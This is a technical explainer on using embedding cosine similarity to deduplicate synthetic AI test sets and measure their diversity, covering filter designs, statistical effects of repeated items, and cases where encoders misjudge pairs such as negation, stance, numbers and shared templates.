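# Embedding Similarity as a Measure of Diversity in Synthetic Test Sets

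## What is embedding deduplication, and why is it used on synthetic test sets?

Embedding deduplication removes near-duplicate texts from a collection. A trained model called an encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A program then compares the embeddings and, when two are more similar than a chosen threshold, discards one of the two texts. Developers of AI evaluations use this method on synthetic test sets, whose items (questions, prompts or scenarios) come wholly or mostly from a language model.

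Synthetic test sets are cheap to produce. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) used two language models to write and check 2,080 candidate exam questions from textbooks for about $515 in fees, in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*. But a model asked for two thousand questions may write the same question many times in different words. Developers usually remove these repeats by deduplication, and they often describe the remaining items as diverse.

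### Why models repeat themselves

Much of the repetition seems to come from the later stages of training. A base model learns only to continue text, but developers then fine-tune it on example answers and human preferences, which narrows its output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this narrowing across 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, by sampling 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. By their estimate, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, and 16 from the finished models to about 1.8. The loss depended heavily on the training data. Fine-tuning on worked solutions from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, while a version trained on broader sources had lost 38% at the same stage. Variety of vocabulary held steady or rose, so the finished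 models were expressing much the same content in different words. These estimates of diversity of meaning rely on embeddings, so they share any faults embeddings have.

Human raters may be partly responsible for this narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer whichever of two answers has the higher probability under a base model, even when both are equally correct, so a model trained on their choices drifts towards conventional answers. But the paper also found that, with some models and datasets, fine-tuning left the output more varied than its target.

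Some of the evidence does not depend on embeddings. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor involving time, produced two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label, from the text alone, what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The rest were spread across 36 other comparisons, so they reject the two-cluster description but do not dispute that the answers are concentrated. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) found similar repetition in 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models relied heavily on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhyming pairs, which a reader could not notice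 from any one poem.

All of these results concern free answers to a given prompt. Developers writing test items usually vary the prompt, with a new topic or textbook chapter each time, which should reduce repetition, though it is unknown by how much. There is less direct evidence from item writing. Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) generated test sets with *STELLAR-E*, a system built at Deutsche Bank, and requested 50 instructions at a time, partly to avoid the repetition common in larger batches. Islam and colleagues showed their generator every question it had already written for a chapter and told it not to produce near-duplicates. Their embedding filter still removed 151 of the 2,006 questions that had passed every other check, about 13% of those in corporate finance and 3% of those in machine learning. These counts depend on the similarity limit they chose, so they are only a rough guide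 to how often the generator repeated itself.

### What repetition does to a test

Repeated items make a result look more precise than it is. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the 200 queries about hazardous chemistry and biology in *FUSE*, their framework for measuring dangerous capabilities. They cut each query into overlapping strings of eight characters and computed the share of strings that each pair of queries had in common. At a cut-off of 0.80, 38 queries were redundant, leaving 162 distinct ones. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent items, so an interval calculated as if all 200 queries were independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11.

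This result applies only loosely to synthetic test sets. Jin and colleagues compiled their queries from existing benchmarks, and all the redundancy came from one benchmark. They also measured shared characters, whereas a developer using embeddings would try to measure shared meaning. Character overlap misses paraphrases and can flag two different questions that quote the same long passage, so the true number of distinct queries could be higher or lower than 162.

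The factor of 1.11 is also rather mild. It fits a set that keeps one query per group of near-duplicates, or that gives each group the weight of one query. If all 200 stay in and count equally, the loss of precision depends on how alike a model's scores are within each group. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the correction:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

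Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. The largest groups in the FUSE set held 12, 9 and 7 queries. If scores were identical within each group, the set's group sizes would increase the standard error by a factor of about 1.56, and the 200 queries would carry as much information as 82 independent ones. If scores within each group were unrelated, no correction would be needed. A factor of 1.11 corresponds to a within-group correlation of about 0.16, which is possible but seems low for near-copies.

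Sets built from templates can fare much worse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the standard approximation, in which the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ for families of m prompts whose scores correlate at ρ. For families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. An analyst can correct for this afterwards, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the corrected standard errors are still too small when a benchmark draws on few sources, and some draw on two to ten. Removing the repeats beforehand seems simpler.

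Repetition also gives the repeated scenarios more weight in the average score. The largest FUSE group supplies 12 of 200 queries, or 6% of the score, whereas a single query among 162 would supply 0.6%. Jin and colleagues point out that duplication does not shift the mean in expectation, which holds if the repeated queries are neither easier nor harder than the rest. A developer whose generator keeps producing the same scenario has little reason to assume this.

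### Cosine similarity

An encoder's output is usually several hundred numbers long. One popular small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 for any sentence. The numbers have no individual meaning, but together they fix a direction in a space of 384 dimensions, and training pushes texts with related meanings towards related directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such directions:

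cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose item A has the embedding (4, 3) and item B has the embedding (3, 4). The products of their coordinates sum to 12 + 12 = 24, and each vector has length 5, so their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling A to (8, 6) doesn't change the similarity, which depends only on direction. A third item, C, has the embedding (7, 24) and length 25. Its similarity is 117/125, or about 0.94, to B and 100/125 = 0.80 to A.

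### The filter

The commonest filter is greedy, meaning that it settles each item's fate once, in order, and never goes back:

1. Embed every item.
2. Keep the first item.
3. Compare the next item with all the items kept so far.
4. Discard it if its highest similarity to any of them exceeds the threshold, and otherwise keep it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no items remain.

Islam and colleagues use this procedure with a threshold of 0.90. They embed each question together with the text of its correct answer and compare questions only within a chapter, so they never compare two questions on the same theorem from different textbooks. *STELLAR* (2026), a search-based testing tool unrelated to STELLAR-E, discards generated test inputs with similarity above 0.8. Such thresholds often have little justification. Encoders also distribute similarity scores differently, so 0.8 with one may be stricter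 or looser than 0.8 with another.

The filter can make two kinds of error. In a false merge, it treats two items that test different things as duplicates and removes one. In a missed duplicate, it keeps two items that test the same thing in different words.

The outcome also depends on the order in which the filter processes the items. For example, with a threshold of 0.90, if A comes first, the filter keeps A, discards B because its similarity to A is 0.96, and keeps C because its similarity to A is only 0.80. If B comes first, the filter keeps B and discards both A and C, since each exceeds the threshold with B. In practice, the items are often processed in the order the generator wrote them.

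Clustering removes most of this dependence. Shashidhar and colleagues' *YourBench* (2025), an open-source tool that turns a user's documents into a test set, runs the DBSCAN algorithm on the question embeddings. DBSCAN starts from an item with enough close neighbours, here at a similarity above 0.9, and puts them all in one cluster. If any of those neighbours also has enough close neighbours, DBSCAN adds them too, and it repeats this until there are none left to add. YourBench keeps one representative question from each cluster, such as the most central, and every question that belongs to no cluster. The drawback is that clusters can chain together items that are not close to each other. If one close neighbour is enough to extend a cluster, A, B and C end up together because B is close to both A and C, although the similarity between A and C is only 0.80. Only one of the three is then kept,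 whatever the order.

YourBench then weights each representative by the size of its cluster, so a question representing a cluster of twelve counts twelve times in the final score. The rationale is that a concept that appears in many of the generated questions is probably salient in the source document. The weighted score approximates that of the unfiltered set with fewer questions, but it also restores the influence of repeated questions that deduplication removed. With one representative for each of FUSE's groups, equal weights would give the precision of 162 independent items, and weighting by cluster size would bring that back down to 82. Jin and colleagues instead weight by the inverse of group size in one of their analyses.

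STELLAR-E's "similarity threshold" of 0.3 is actually a minimum distance. The filter discards an item that lies closer than 0.3 to another. If the distance is one minus the cosine, this is equivalent to a similarity threshold of 0.7. Sordo and colleagues also had a language model grade Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers out of 10. On their English set, the average was 9.43 without the filter and 9.14 with it, compared with 8.17 on the human-written benchmark that the set imitates. The filter therefore made the set a little harder, though it was still easier than the benchmark. On the Italian set, the filter changed the average by only 0.05.

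### A score for the whole set

The same cosine also serves a quite different purpose. Instead of deciding about pairs, a developer can average over all of them and report one number for the set, the mean pairwise cosine distance:

D = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

The set has n items with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items. For A, B and C, the distances are 0.04, 0.064 and 0.20, so D is about 0.10. YourBench combines D with a measure of how evenly the questions fall into clusters, and uses the result to compare the models that write the questions. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.93 for diversity on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 0.26, and human raters judged its questions valid more often than any other model's.

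*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of this kind for its test set of 160 model-written workplace scenarios. In each scenario, several AI agents hold private facts and must pass the right ones to the right colleagues. The mean similarity over all 12,720 pairs of scenarios was 0.42 (a distance of 0.58), which the paper interprets as low redundancy.

However, an average over so many pairs barely changes when the set contains duplicates. Suppose the set had contained only 80 different scenarios, with a mean similarity of 0.42 among themselves, and each had appeared twice, word for word. Then 80 of the 12,720 pairs would be identical, and the mean would rise to 0.424. Half the set would be redundant, but the published figure, rounded to two decimals, would be the same. A pairwise filter would catch every copy, but it would not show whether the remaining 80 scenarios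 covered a broad or narrow range. The average is more sensitive to that range, though it may not indicate how many distinct concepts the set contains.

The breakdown by industry is more informative than the overall mean. Scenarios from the same sector had a mean similarity of 0.66, and scenarios from different sectors 0.39. There are eight sectors of 20 scenarios each, so 88% of all pairs cross a sector boundary, and the overall mean mostly reflects differences between sectors, such as healthcare and defence. The embedded text includes the name of the sector, which creates part of the gap. It omits the agents' private facts and the rules on sharing them, which are what the benchmark tests. Two scenarios could therefore pose the same disclosure problem in a hospital and in a bank and still have a low similarity score.

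### From word overlap to embeddings

Filters for model-written text began with words. Self-Instruct, a 2022 method by Yizhong Wang and colleagues for having a language model write its own training instructions, admitted a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already in the pool was below 0.7. ROUGE-L is a measure of lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, and it also requires the shared words to come in the same order. (Sordo and colleagues credit Self-Instruct with filtering by embedding distance, but its rule compared words.)

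Embedding filters became prominent through their use on training data. SemDeDup, which Abbas and colleagues published in 2023, embeds a dataset, sorts it into clusters and removes items that lie too close together within a cluster. They could discard about half of a large collection of captioned images with little loss in the performance of the model they trained on the rest.

*Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for training image generators, offers the clearest case for comparing embeddings instead of words. Language models often write prompts that share a template and differ in one critical detail, and the dataset's developers worried that a word-based filter would remove them. They filtered by the cosine similarity of embeddings instead, with a threshold of 0.8, and kept about 5.6 million prompts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) also found that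 cosine similarity usually separated reworded duplicates from other pairs better than word-overlap measures did.

By 2025 embedding deduplication had spread to test sets, and Sordo and colleagues now call it standard practice. Mistaking distinct examples for duplicates can do more harm in a test set than in training data, where thousands of similar examples remain. A test set may have only one item that tests for a given failure, and if the filter removes it, the set no longer covers that failure.

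### What "different" can mean

Two items can differ in wording, topic, stance (the position a text takes on its topic), the skill or mechanism they test, or the behaviour they bring out in a model. The invented items below belong to a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

| Item | Text | Main difference from item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user says vaccines do more harm than good and asks the assistant to agree. | |
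| 2 | Someone insists that jabs hurt more people than they help, and wants the chatbot to say so. | Wording |
| 3 | A user says the moon landings were staged and asks the assistant to agree. | Topic |
| 4 | A user says vaccines do more good than harm and asks the assistant to agree. | Stance |
| 5 | A user says vaccines do more harm than good and asks the assistant for a leaflet to give to parents. | Mechanism: producing misinformation on request |
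| 6 | A user says for the tenth time, now angrily, that vaccines do more harm than good and asks the assistant to agree. | Behaviour: a model that holds firm on item 1 may give way |

Item 2 adds almost nothing to the test, but item 4 adds a great deal because agreement is the right answer there. A developer needs both items 1 and 4 to distinguish a model that follows the user, and so agrees with both, from one that follows the evidence and agrees only with 4. Items 1 and 4 contain exactly the same words, while items 1 and 2 share very few, so a filter based on word counts would wrongly treat item 4 as a duplicate and keep item 2.

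A test set has conceptual diversity to the extent that it tests many different things, however it words them. Its behavioural coverage is the share of the behaviours of interest that at least one item can elicit. Coverage is harder to judge by reading the items because it depends on the model under test. A developer has to run both item 1 and item 6 to find out whether item 6 reveals anything that item 1 does not.

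Developers sometimes define "duplicate" in more than one way within a single pipeline. In the prompt that Islam and colleagues give their generator, two questions are duplicates if they test the same concept, rely on the same method or follow the same line of reasoning, even when the wording, numbers and scenario differ. By that rule, item 3 duplicates item 1. The filter that runs afterwards instead treats two questions as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.90. Reviewers who read every question in a random tenth of the chapters found no duplicates, so the two rules together were sufficient in that sample. But the cosine formula contains no terms for concepts, methods or reasoning, so any agreement between the two rules depends on what the encoder learned in training.

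## What does cosine similarity between two test items measure?

For most encoders, a high cosine similarity means that two texts share a subject and much of their vocabulary. The score depends much less on whether they take the same position or pose the same problem. This is largely because of how developers train encoders.

### Contrastive training

Most sentence encoders learn by contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search query and a passage that answers it, and adjust the encoder until the members of each pair are more similar to each other than to other texts. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, gives the usual loss for a query q and its matching passage p⁺. With cosine as the similarity, it is:

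L = −log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum runs over the matching passage and a set of non-matching ones, called negatives. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to small differences in similarity. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a family of encoders, uses 0.02. At that temperature, a match with similarity 0.80 and a negative with similarity 0.30 give a loss of about 10⁻¹¹, so the encoder learns almost nothing from the comparison. If the negative's similarity is 0.78, the loss is 0.31.

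In early training, the negatives are mostly passages that belong to other queries, and few share the query's subject. An encoder can separate them from the query by topic alone, which brings the loss close to zero whatever else the embedding contains. Developers later add "hard" negatives, which resemble the query more closely and force finer distinctions, though not necessarily of stance. For a query such as "are vaccines safe?", passages on both sides may count as good answers, and training then pulls both towards the query and so towards each other. There are exceptions, such as SimCSE, a 2021 training method that uses contradictory sentences as hard negatives.

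Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, proved that a simple form of contrastive training recovers topics. They cut documents in half and trained a model to tell whether two halves came from the same document. If each document has a single topic and its words depend on nothing else, their result for the ideal model is equivalent to scoring halves x and x′ by

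Σₖ P(k | x) P(k | x′) / P(k)

where k runs over the topics. This is a dot product of the two halves' topic probabilities, with more weight on rare topics. The proof cannot show that real encoders neglect stance, because its documents are unordered collections of words and have no stance to neglect.

The features an encoder keeps depend on the pairs of texts it is trained on. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) that, under idealised assumptions, contrastive training recovers the features that both members of a pair always share and discards those that vary. A query and its answer nearly always share a topic but rarely a stance, since most queries have none. *TATA* (2023), a system for detecting stance, instead trains part of its encoder on pairs of texts that take the same stance.

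The contributions of individual words fit this account. In *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) split similarity scores into contributions from pairs of tokens (words or parts of words), one from each text. The encoders relied mainly on nouns and verbs. In one example, the encoder correctly matched "not … good" with "bad", so encoders can register negation. But the nouns and verbs that two texts share can outweigh the effect of a single "not" on the score.

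### The Proxy Presumption

Developers who call a filtered test set diverse are using cosine distance as a proxy for conceptual diversity. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the general practice of using a convenient geometric quantity to measure a concept, such as novelty or bias, without checking that it measures that concept. The paper calls for evidence of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. Such a score should agree with an independent measure of the concept, such as expert ratings, and nuisance features such as topic, style and length should not explain the score. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts. Only one fully met the review's standard for agreement with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out nuisance features.

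Their argument about cosine similarity divides each embedding into a part c, which represents the concept of interest, and a part z, which represents the nuisance features. Even if an encoder keeps the two perfectly separate, the cosine combines them:

cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) = (cᵢ · cⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ) / [ √(‖cᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ‖²) √(‖cⱼ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖²) ]

Suppose that z represents topic and has length 3 in every item, while c has length 1. The denominator is then 10. Two items on the same topic with opposite concepts score (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and two items on unrelated topics with the same concept score (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1. A filter with a threshold of 0.75 falsely merges the first pair, which test opposite things, and misses the second pair, which are duplicates. In the sycophancy test above, it would discard one of the two items whose users hold opposite views on vaccines, but it would not treat the vaccine sceptic and the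 moon-landing sceptic as duplicates. With these pairs, the items that share a concept score higher only if z is less than about 1.4 times as long as c.

Cosine similarity works better when all the items share a topic. Scores then run from 0.8 for opposite concepts to 1 for identical ones, so the cosine ranks the pairs correctly and only the threshold needs adjusting. This is a reason to compare items within a topic, as Islam and colleagues do within textbook chapters. But a general knowledge exam is supposed to cover many topics, so a low similarity between a question on vaccines and one on the moon landings is correct.

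Li and colleagues also give an impossibility result, but it has little bearing on filters. It assumes that a model learns from unlabelled text alone and that the hidden factors behind the text follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which looks the same from every direction. Rotating the factors then leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, so the model cannot identify which direction corresponds to c. Sentence encoders, however, learn from pairs, which are a form of supervision, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that pairs can separate shared features from varying ones. Rotation also preserves angles, so the ambiguity matters only for reading a concept off a single coordinate and does not affect the cosine between two whole embeddings.

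These objections don't affect the cosine formula because it assumes from the start that c and z are perfectly separated. The length of z in real encoders has to be measured, and Li and colleagues give weak evidence about it. They used embeddings to estimate the probability that a comment expressed gratitude, and found that topic features alone explained 78% of the variance in the estimates. But they derived the topic features from word frequencies. The word "thanks" is both one of these features and the clearest sign of gratitude, so the 78% figure doesn't separate nuisance from concept.

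Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested the matter more directly. They took opinions that people had written in online deliberations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice, once with the same stance in new words and once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. An encoder passed if it placed the same-stance version closer to the original. Over 875 such triplets, where chance is 50%, the results were:

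| Encoder | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 27.4% |
| BGE-large | 6.3% | 32.8% |

Both versions keep the original topic, so wording is the nuisance factor, and in three of the four encoders it usually affected similarity more than stance did. The same encoders were 58% to 65% accurate on real participants' preferences, probably because people who agree often use similar words.

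However, the embeddings did contain the stance. Blair and colleagues left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used participants' votes to fit a separate linear map to its embeddings for each deliberation. Distances in the mapped space identified the right version 81.1% of the time, although the fitting had not used any rewritten opinions. This is what we would expect from the c-and-z argument if c is present but too short. The result should carry over fairly well to test items that differ in stance, but it is less informative about items that differ in the mechanism they test or the behaviour they elicit.

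### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that the cosine between two learned embeddings can be arbitrary. They studied matrix factorisation, which recommender systems use to predict what people will like. The model learns a vector for each user and each product, and predicts from their dot product. Multiplying the first coordinate of every product vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by 3 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it changes the cosines between products. For example, two products at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. After the rescaling they are at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Under one common training objective, the original and rescaled vectors score equally well.

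Steck and colleagues' proofs cover only linear models, and even there a second common objective gives unique cosines. They expect similar problems in deep networks and suggest training on cosine similarity itself as a remedy. Contrastive sentence encoders generally do this already. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, points out that such training scales every vector to length 1 before computing the loss, so the optimiser can no longer stretch coordinates arbitrarily. The warning still applies to embeddings trained with raw dot products, even if they are normalised afterwards.

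Bouhsine seems right that the cosines of sentence encoders are not arbitrary in this sense, but the further claim that they reflect genuine semantic relationships needs separate evidence. Training determines how much weight each feature gets, and it may well make a topic component three times as long as the component a test developer cares about.

### Why scores from different encoders are not comparable

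Encoders also differ in how evenly they spread their embeddings. Many place them in a narrow part of the space (anisotropy), so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, embedded the same sample of Reddit comments with three models. Random pairs had a mean similarity of 0.924 with DeBERTa, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. With DeBERTa, a typical pair of unrelated comments would count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.90. DeBERTa is an extreme case because it is a general language model not trained for sentence similarity, but BGE and mpnet are both popular sentence encoders, and their means still differ by 0.41.

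A raw cosine similarity means little without the average for random pairs from the same encoder. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) points out that if random pairs of word embeddings average 0.99, a similarity of 0.95 indicates that two words are unusually different.

A high baseline does not necessarily make cosine worse at ranking pairs. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 encoders. On the ten encoders with well-spread variance, including BGE, the alternatives did not usefully improve on cosine. On the nine where a few dimensions held much of the variance, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with the correct labels by 0.055 on average. Most encoders trained for similarity were in the well-spread group, but E5-Mistral was not. BGE can therefore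 rank pairs about as well with cosine as with any other simple measure, despite its high baseline.

Two representations can also produce similar average similarity scores but lead to different decisions when a threshold is applied. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) measured the similarity of articles on the same topics under two representations. The means were 0.833 and 0.820, but 46% of topics exceeded 0.9 under one representation and 36% under the other.

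Cosine similarity can also depend on text length. When Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments to their first ten words, the mean similarity under BGE was 0.452, compared with 0.612 at 150 words. Under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With an encoder like BGE, a fixed threshold will probably flag long scenarios as too similar more often than short questions. Subtracting the average embedding from each text's embedding is a common remedy for a high baseline, but Liu and Shu show that this can introduce a new dependence on length and reverse a real effect. They recommend comparing texts of similar length instead.

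### Templates and preambles

Generated test items often share a template or a long preamble, such as a description of the company where an AI agent works. Any such shared component raises the similarity of every pair. As a simplification, suppose that each embedding is the sum of a template part, identical in all items, and a part of the item's own at a right angle to it. If the template accounts for a share s of each embedding's squared length, and the items' own parts have cosine similarity ρ, then

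cos = s + (1 − s)ρ

| Template's share s | Score for items with unrelated content | Content similarity ρ at which the score reaches 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.90 therefore becomes much stricter as the template grows. If every item uses the same template, the pairs keep the same similarity ranking, and raising the threshold corrects the problem. A set with several templates is harder to handle. With s = 0.8 and unrelated templates, two items with the same content in different templates score 0.20, while two items with unrelated content in the same template score 0.80, so no threshold can classify both pairs correctly.

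Real encoders process the template and the content together, so the effect will not follow this formula exactly. No one seems to have measured it directly on generated test items, but related evidence suggests it is substantial. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about research grants that have a similarity of 0.98 although one negates the other. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) reports that documents from the same administrative template were close together in embedding space even when their phrasing varied.

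A preamble also comes at the start of an item, where text tends to affect the embedding most. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, found that inserting irrelevant text at the start of a document, or removing text there, lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than the same change at the end. *Dwell in the Beginning* (2024) found the bias already present after contrastive pre-training. The strength of the bias varies by encoder. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measured how well encoders retrieved a passage when the answer to a question came early or late in it. On a 100-point scale, the score for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 85.2 when the answer was in the first 100 characters to 71.1 when it was beyond the first 500, while the score for NV-embed-v2 fell only from 93.0 to 90.7. The simplest precaution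 is to remove the shared preamble before embedding the items.

### Telling the encoder what to compare

Some encoders accept an instruction along with the text, which should let a developer ask for similarity in what an item tests. InstructOR, an early example, places the instruction before the text and learns from pairs that suit many instructions. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) notes that each new instruction requires re-embedding the whole collection. For a few thousand items, this takes little compute.

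Whether encoders follow such instructions is less certain. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked three of them to find arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Fine-tuning on arguments with opposite stances reduced this to 2%. But on another dataset, it raised the share of arguments with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%, a side effect that Sparacino and colleagues call topical collapse. More varied training data reduced this effect in the stronger encoders. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) concludes that standard evaluations may overestimate how well encoders follow instructions, and that distracting texts similar to the query expose the weakness. Both papers test retrieval,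 where only the query carries an instruction. A filter would attach the same instruction to both items, so it could do better or worse.

A newer method, from *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026), needs no training. A language model reads the instruction and the text, and an ordinary encoder then uses that model's attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others. The parts of the text relevant to the instruction then dominate the embedding. This worked for nearly every combination of six language models and ten encoders, but it is not yet known whether the method can pick out something as abstract as the mechanism an item tests.

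*C-STS* (2023) is a dataset for conditional similarity, in which people rate how similar two sentences are in a stated respect, called the condition. The same pair can receive very different ratings under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, the user who wants agreement about vaccines and the user who wants a leaflet have similar beliefs but make different requests. Encoders and generative models both struggled with the task in 2023, but those results are weak evidence about current models. Some of the difficulty also came from labeling errors. *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* (2024) re-annotated 2,834 of the pairs and used a model's answers to questions about each condition to find faulty labels and improve predictions.

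Developers could also learn the right weighting from examples. The linear map that Blair and colleagues fitted outperformed their fine-tuned encoder once it was trained on about 50 labelled triplets per topic. A developer could label a similar number of item triplets by marking the two items that test the same thing, though votes on opinions may be easier to predict than judgements about test items.

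The most direct option is to embed a description of what the item tests instead of the item. Li and colleagues recommend having a language model extract only the content relevant to the concept, but did not test this. *Answer is All You Need* (2024) develops a related method, InBedder, which treats the instruction as a question about the text and builds the embedding from the answer. For a test item, the question might be "What would a model have to do wrong to fail this?"

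Extraction removes the preamble and most of the incidental wording, but it can introduce a new template if every description begins "This item tests whether the model". Its usefulness also depends on how specific the descriptions are. A language model might give the same description, "agreement with a false claim about vaccines", to the item with the calm vaccine sceptic and the item with the sceptic who angrily repeats the claim for the tenth time. The two descriptions would then have a similarity of 1, so a filter with any threshold below 1 would discard one of the items.

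## Which pairs of test items does it misjudge?

Cosine similarity tends to wrongly mark two items as duplicates when a small edit changes what is tested, and to miss duplicates when an item is fully rewritten but still tests the same thing. Most of the evidence on both errors comes from single sentences and short instructions, which are simpler than most test items.

### False merges

Negation is the best-known cause of misjudged pairs. A medical exam might include the questions "Which of these drugs is safe in pregnancy?" and "Which of these drugs is not safe in pregnancy?" A model that overlooks the "not" will get only one of them right, so a developer needs both questions to detect the fault.

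Early evidence that embeddings place contradictory sentences close together came from biomedicine. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compared three small groups of sentence pairs: 11 that experts had rated highly similar, 13 in which one sentence negated the other, and 7 in which an antonym reversed the meaning. All six models tested gave the negated and antonym pairs a higher average similarity than the similar pairs. With sent2vec, the averages were 0.967 for the negated pairs, 0.983 for the antonym pairs and 0.706 for the similar pairs. But with one of the other models, the negated pairs averaged only 0.007 higher than the similar pairs, and the groups were too small for a useful significance test. The models also predate today's contrastively trained encoders.

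Newer general-purpose encoders still tend to give a sentence and its negation a high similarity. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measured this effect in two models that match text with audio. In one, WAVE-7B, negating a sound in a text query moved the embedding only 12% as far as naming a different sound. Queries that swapped the present and absent sounds, such as "rain without thunder" and "thunder without rain", had a similarity of 0.90. These queries contain little besides the names of a few sounds, so the figures may not hold exactly for longer test items.

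Swapped roles are a related problem. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists them, along with negation, among the small edits that change a sentence's meaning. A whistleblowing test might include an employee who reports a manager for fraud and a manager who reports an employee for fraud. The two descriptions use the same words, but the person reporting faces different risks.

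Changing a quantity can matter just as much. One item might ask whether a healthy adult can take 4 grams of paracetamol in a day, and another might ask about 40 grams. Four grams is the usual daily maximum, and 40 can be fatal. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 encoders, the similarity between two numbers followed their written form more closely than their size. Such an encoder might place 4 closer to 40 than to 5.

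Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, measured how much different deliberate errors in translations affect similarity under the popular encoder all-mpnet-base-v2. On their scale, an unrelated translation scored 0.98, a negation 0.14, an antonym 0.07 and a changed number 0.01.

Merging items that differ only in a number is sometimes right. Islam and colleagues count two exam questions as duplicates if they use the same method with different numbers, which seems right for most arithmetic problems. But a similarity threshold applies the same rule to dosage questions, where the number can matter more.

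Changing a single word can also weaken an obligation. In a test of AI agents, one item might include a company policy that staff "must" get approval before issuing a refund, and another might replace "must" with "should". An agent that issues the refund without approval breaks the first policy but may be making a reasonable exception to the second.

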